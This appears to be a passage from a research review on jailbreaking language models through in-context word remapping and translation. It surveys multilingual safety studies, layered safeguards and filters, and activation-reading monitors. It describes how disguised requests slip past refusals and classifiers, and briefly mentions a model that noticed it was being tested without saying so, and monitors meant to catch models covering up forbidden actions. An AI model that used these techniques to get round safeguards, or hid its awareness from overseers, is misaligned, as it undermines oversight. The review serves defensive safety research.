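Each test also needs a permitted meaning, such as "lamp" meaning canary, and ordinary questions about letters and lamps. If safety training fails on remapped words because it never covered them, as the idea of mismatched generalisation suggests, training on enough varied definitions should produce a large harm gap even when "lamp" means rat. A model that had merely learned to distrust the word "letter" would do well only when that word appeared, and it might also refuse to explain how to post a letter.

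## Evidence from deployed systems and surveys of many models

Most of the experiments on hidden states and training used open models, which are weaker than the best commercial assistants. Observing deployed systems adds evidence about commercial models, requests from real users, and several safeguards working at once, but outsiders normally see only the reply.

### What a refusal reveals from outside

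Suppose a chatbot that may not discuss mice declines a question about what "letters" eat, where "letters" is code for mice. The model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the prompt or the reply. If the model refuses 60% of such questions and a filter blocks 80% of the rest, users get an answer 8% of the time. This looks the same from outside as a model that refuses 92% with no filter, but the first model would answer 40% of the questions in a product without the filter.

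Some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards hand requests to a weaker model, so there is no refusal to observe. At the launch in June 2026, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. In a personal blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that users thought Fable 5 had got worse, until an outside tester showed that Opus 4.8 was answering the hardest tasks. Paddo also reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. If so, counting those successes against Fable would attribute them to the wrong model.

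Mythos 5.1 differs from Fable 5.1 only in its looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models. paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. Sending the same remapped requests to both versions would show how many refusals Fable's stricter safeguards add. However, only vetted organisations can use Mythos, and because it also keeps some safeguards, the comparison would not isolate the model's own refusals.

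Statistics from real traffic have a different weakness because they count only the times a safeguard triggered. A remapped request that every safeguard misses looks like an ordinary conversation in the records. The 5% figure therefore indicates how often safeguards interrupt users, but not how much misuse gets through.

### A survey of ten languages

Translating a request, like encoding it, changes its form but is meant to preserve its meaning. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that the share of unsafe replies rose from about 11% to 55% as the amount of text available in a language fell. Mismatched generalisation would explain this if models had learned these languages in pretraining but received most of their safety training in English.

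Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested the pattern on newer models. They sent 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages, to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They used 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings for how randomly it chooses words. Each configuration answered every version of each request ten times, which produced about 1.9 million replies. Most of the models were small, fast ones such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

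GPT-5.2 graded the replies. The share of unsafe ones ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across configurations, but such a figure mixes several causes. A model might do badly in Swahili because it is unsafe in general, because Swahili makes every request harder to handle safely, or because a few requests cause trouble only in Swahili. The researchers separated these causes with item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. They model the probability of a safe reply as

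$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \alpha_i\bigl[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\bigr].$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the general robustness of configuration $j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for language $L$. Prompt $i$ has difficulty $\beta_i$ in English. Language $L$ adds $\gamma_L$ to the difficulty of every prompt and a further $\tau_{iL}$ to that of prompt $i$. The factor $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply prompt $i$ separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

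If $\alpha_i$ is 1, a configuration with a robustness of 3 has an 88% probability of replying safely in English to a prompt with a difficulty of 1. The probability drops to 82% if Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt, and to 62% if this prompt is a further 1 point harder in Swahili.

The terms can be estimated separately because every configuration received every prompt in every language. If nearly all configurations do worse on nearly all prompts in Swahili, the method attributes the loss to the language. If only one configuration does worse, the method attributes the loss to that configuration's adjustment for Swahili. If one prompt is harder for most configurations only in Swahili, the method attributes the loss to that combination of prompt and language. Raising $\tau$ for every Swahili prompt has the same effect as raising $\gamma$ for Swahili, so some ambiguity remains.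 To limit it, the researchers used 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages as fixed points, and favoured estimates that kept most values of $\tau$ near zero.

The fitted model scored safe replies above unsafe ones in 94% of random held-out pairs, and in 87.5% when the researchers held out a whole language. When they held out all of one developer's models, the figure fell to 83.4%, below the 86.3% achieved by a plain table of average results for each prompt and language. Results from four developers' models therefore do little to predict how a fifth developer's models differ from the average.

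### Models that are weakest in English

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave more unsafe replies in English than in any other language, including languages with much less training text. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so counting models is more informative. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models.

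The effect was large in Grok, which gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often followed the older pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

In a repeat with a second, machine-translated set of prompts and one reply to each, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. The group was different, with eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer from Grok. Zhang, Patel and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal isn't a quirk of Grok on one set of prompts, which seems right. It also means that a model's least safe language depends partly on the prompts.

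A model could look safe in Bengali because it doesn't understand Bengali. The researchers checked Grok for this and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of replies. They also read 300 pairs of replies from configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the other languages.

The survey did not include matched harmless requests, so it gives no harm gap. Grok may refuse more requests of every kind in Bengali, as Llama did when a template announced an encoding. The results are also harder to interpret because GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, and the survey counted refusals of those as safe too.

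### Whether unfamiliar form explains failure

Six of the 16 models were not safest in English, which is probably the language of most of their safety training, so unfamiliar form alone does not seem to explain failure. Mismatched generalisation is harder to refute, because having little training text in a language can weaken both a model's ability and the effect of its safety training in that language, and either effect could be larger. But Grok's short refusals in Bengali don't look like those of a model too weak to answer.

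The researchers do not propose a mechanism, though they suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently. Unfamiliar form seems to be one influence among several, and it can make a model either more or less cautious. In closed services, some of that caution could also come from filters outside the model.

The same difficulty affects another of the survey's conclusions. Configurations that refused one kind of harm tended to refuse the others, and Zhang, Patel and colleagues infer that refusals of different harms share a mechanism inside the model. The correlation can't establish this, because a developer who trains carefully against theft probably trains carefully against fraud as well, or may use one filter for every kind of harm.

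Difficulty depended on a prompt's meaning as well as its language. After adjusting for each language's general difficulty, 44% of prompts outside the fixed set were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The prompts with the most extra difficulty tended to be about physical matters such as theft and weapons rather than abstract ones such as discrimination.

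Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in these differences, but it accounted for some extreme cases. In one, the translation turned a phrase about starting a car without its key into one about warming the car. A model that answers the question about warming the car hasn't failed to refuse the original, just as a model that takes "letter" literally hasn't failed to refuse a question about mice.

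Native speakers also reviewed 30 extreme cases with perfect translations. In 12 they found a concept foreign to their culture or a change in tone, such as wording that sounded less threatening. The sample is small, but it suggests that a translated request can keep its literal meaning and still lose some of the cues that signal harm. Remapping might weaken those cues in a similar way if the substitute word keeps its innocent associations. The survey is only indirect evidence about remapping, though, because a model learns a translated word's meaning in pretraining but gets a remapped word's new meaning from the prompt.

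### Monitors that describe hidden states

Developers can inspect the hidden states of their own models, among other things that outsiders can't see. In December 2026, Lindsey extended the concern about unwritten reasoning to another company's models, citing OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

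*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which uses two copies of the model under study. One copy describes a hidden state in ordinary language, and the other reconstructs the hidden state from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction as close as possible, so the description has to contain useful information about the hidden state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

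Given the hidden state of "letters" in a remapped question, the tool might describe a small animal that eats crumbs, and an ordinary text filter could then judge that description. Unlike a probe, the tool needs no labelled examples of harm. But its training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the description to be true or complete. If "a letter in a kitchen" allowed nearly as good a reconstruction as "a mouse called a letter", the description could leave out the mouse. Writing a description also takes far more computation than a probe's weighted sum, so describing every token of every conversation is impractical.

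The Jacobian lens, which gives single words instead of sentences, has improved too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that averaging over all token positions lets a few very noisy ones corrupt the readings. Their version groups similar hidden states, fits a separate matrix to each group and learns to give little weight to groups with poor readings. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, though they present the result as preliminary. Reducing noise would help with the layer-by-layer experiments on remapped words, where it makes early readings hard to trust.

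Lindsey's team mainly wants to catch a model's own unwanted behaviour, such as an attempt to cover up a forbidden action. Success at this doesn't establish success at detecting users who disguise their requests. The UK AI Security Institute is also cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (December 2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

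### Filters and the pause in releases

The classifiers around the model are the safeguards that most directly concern disguised requests. In the summary of its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The safety of the public version, Fable 5.1, therefore depends on the model's refusals and these classifiers. Because the model was also better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, Anthropic widened the safety margin there. The classifiers still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

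Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The card came out on the day of release, so this finding reflects testing before the public had access, and its value depends on how hard the testers looked. Anthropic has since tried to make that search more thorough. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building an internal method to find at least as many substantial weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all participants in its public bounty programme combined. The company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run against the biological classifiers from April to September, and declared the goal met in October. The goal concerned the findings as a whole, so meeting it doesn't show whether the system looked for remapped words.

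Developers mostly don't disclose how their products combine text filters with activation monitors. The summary of the September card refers only to "classifiers", a term that covers both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* still gives the most detailed public account, in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A missed attack can have consequences beyond one conversation. Amazon's researchers reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June, and the bypass led to US export controls (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

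In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than adding another classifier and paused general releases until the company's misuse filters improve, as Eadicicco reported. The pause does not withdraw models already on sale, and it is separate from the delay in training Anthropic's next model, which Lotz (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

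Holding back a product costs a company money, so the pause is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic considers its current filters inadequate for its next models. It doesn't show whether the filters miss too many attacks, block too many harmless requests, or both. Anthropic said in September that it aimed to improve on both.

There may be no public measurements of in-context remapping on the frontier models of late 2026. The success rates in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* are for commercial models from 2024. Newer figures may exist in system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, or in the companies' private tests. Without them, nobody outside the companies can tell whether better models and added filters have made remapping harder, or whether the models' greater skill at following new meanings has offset that gain.
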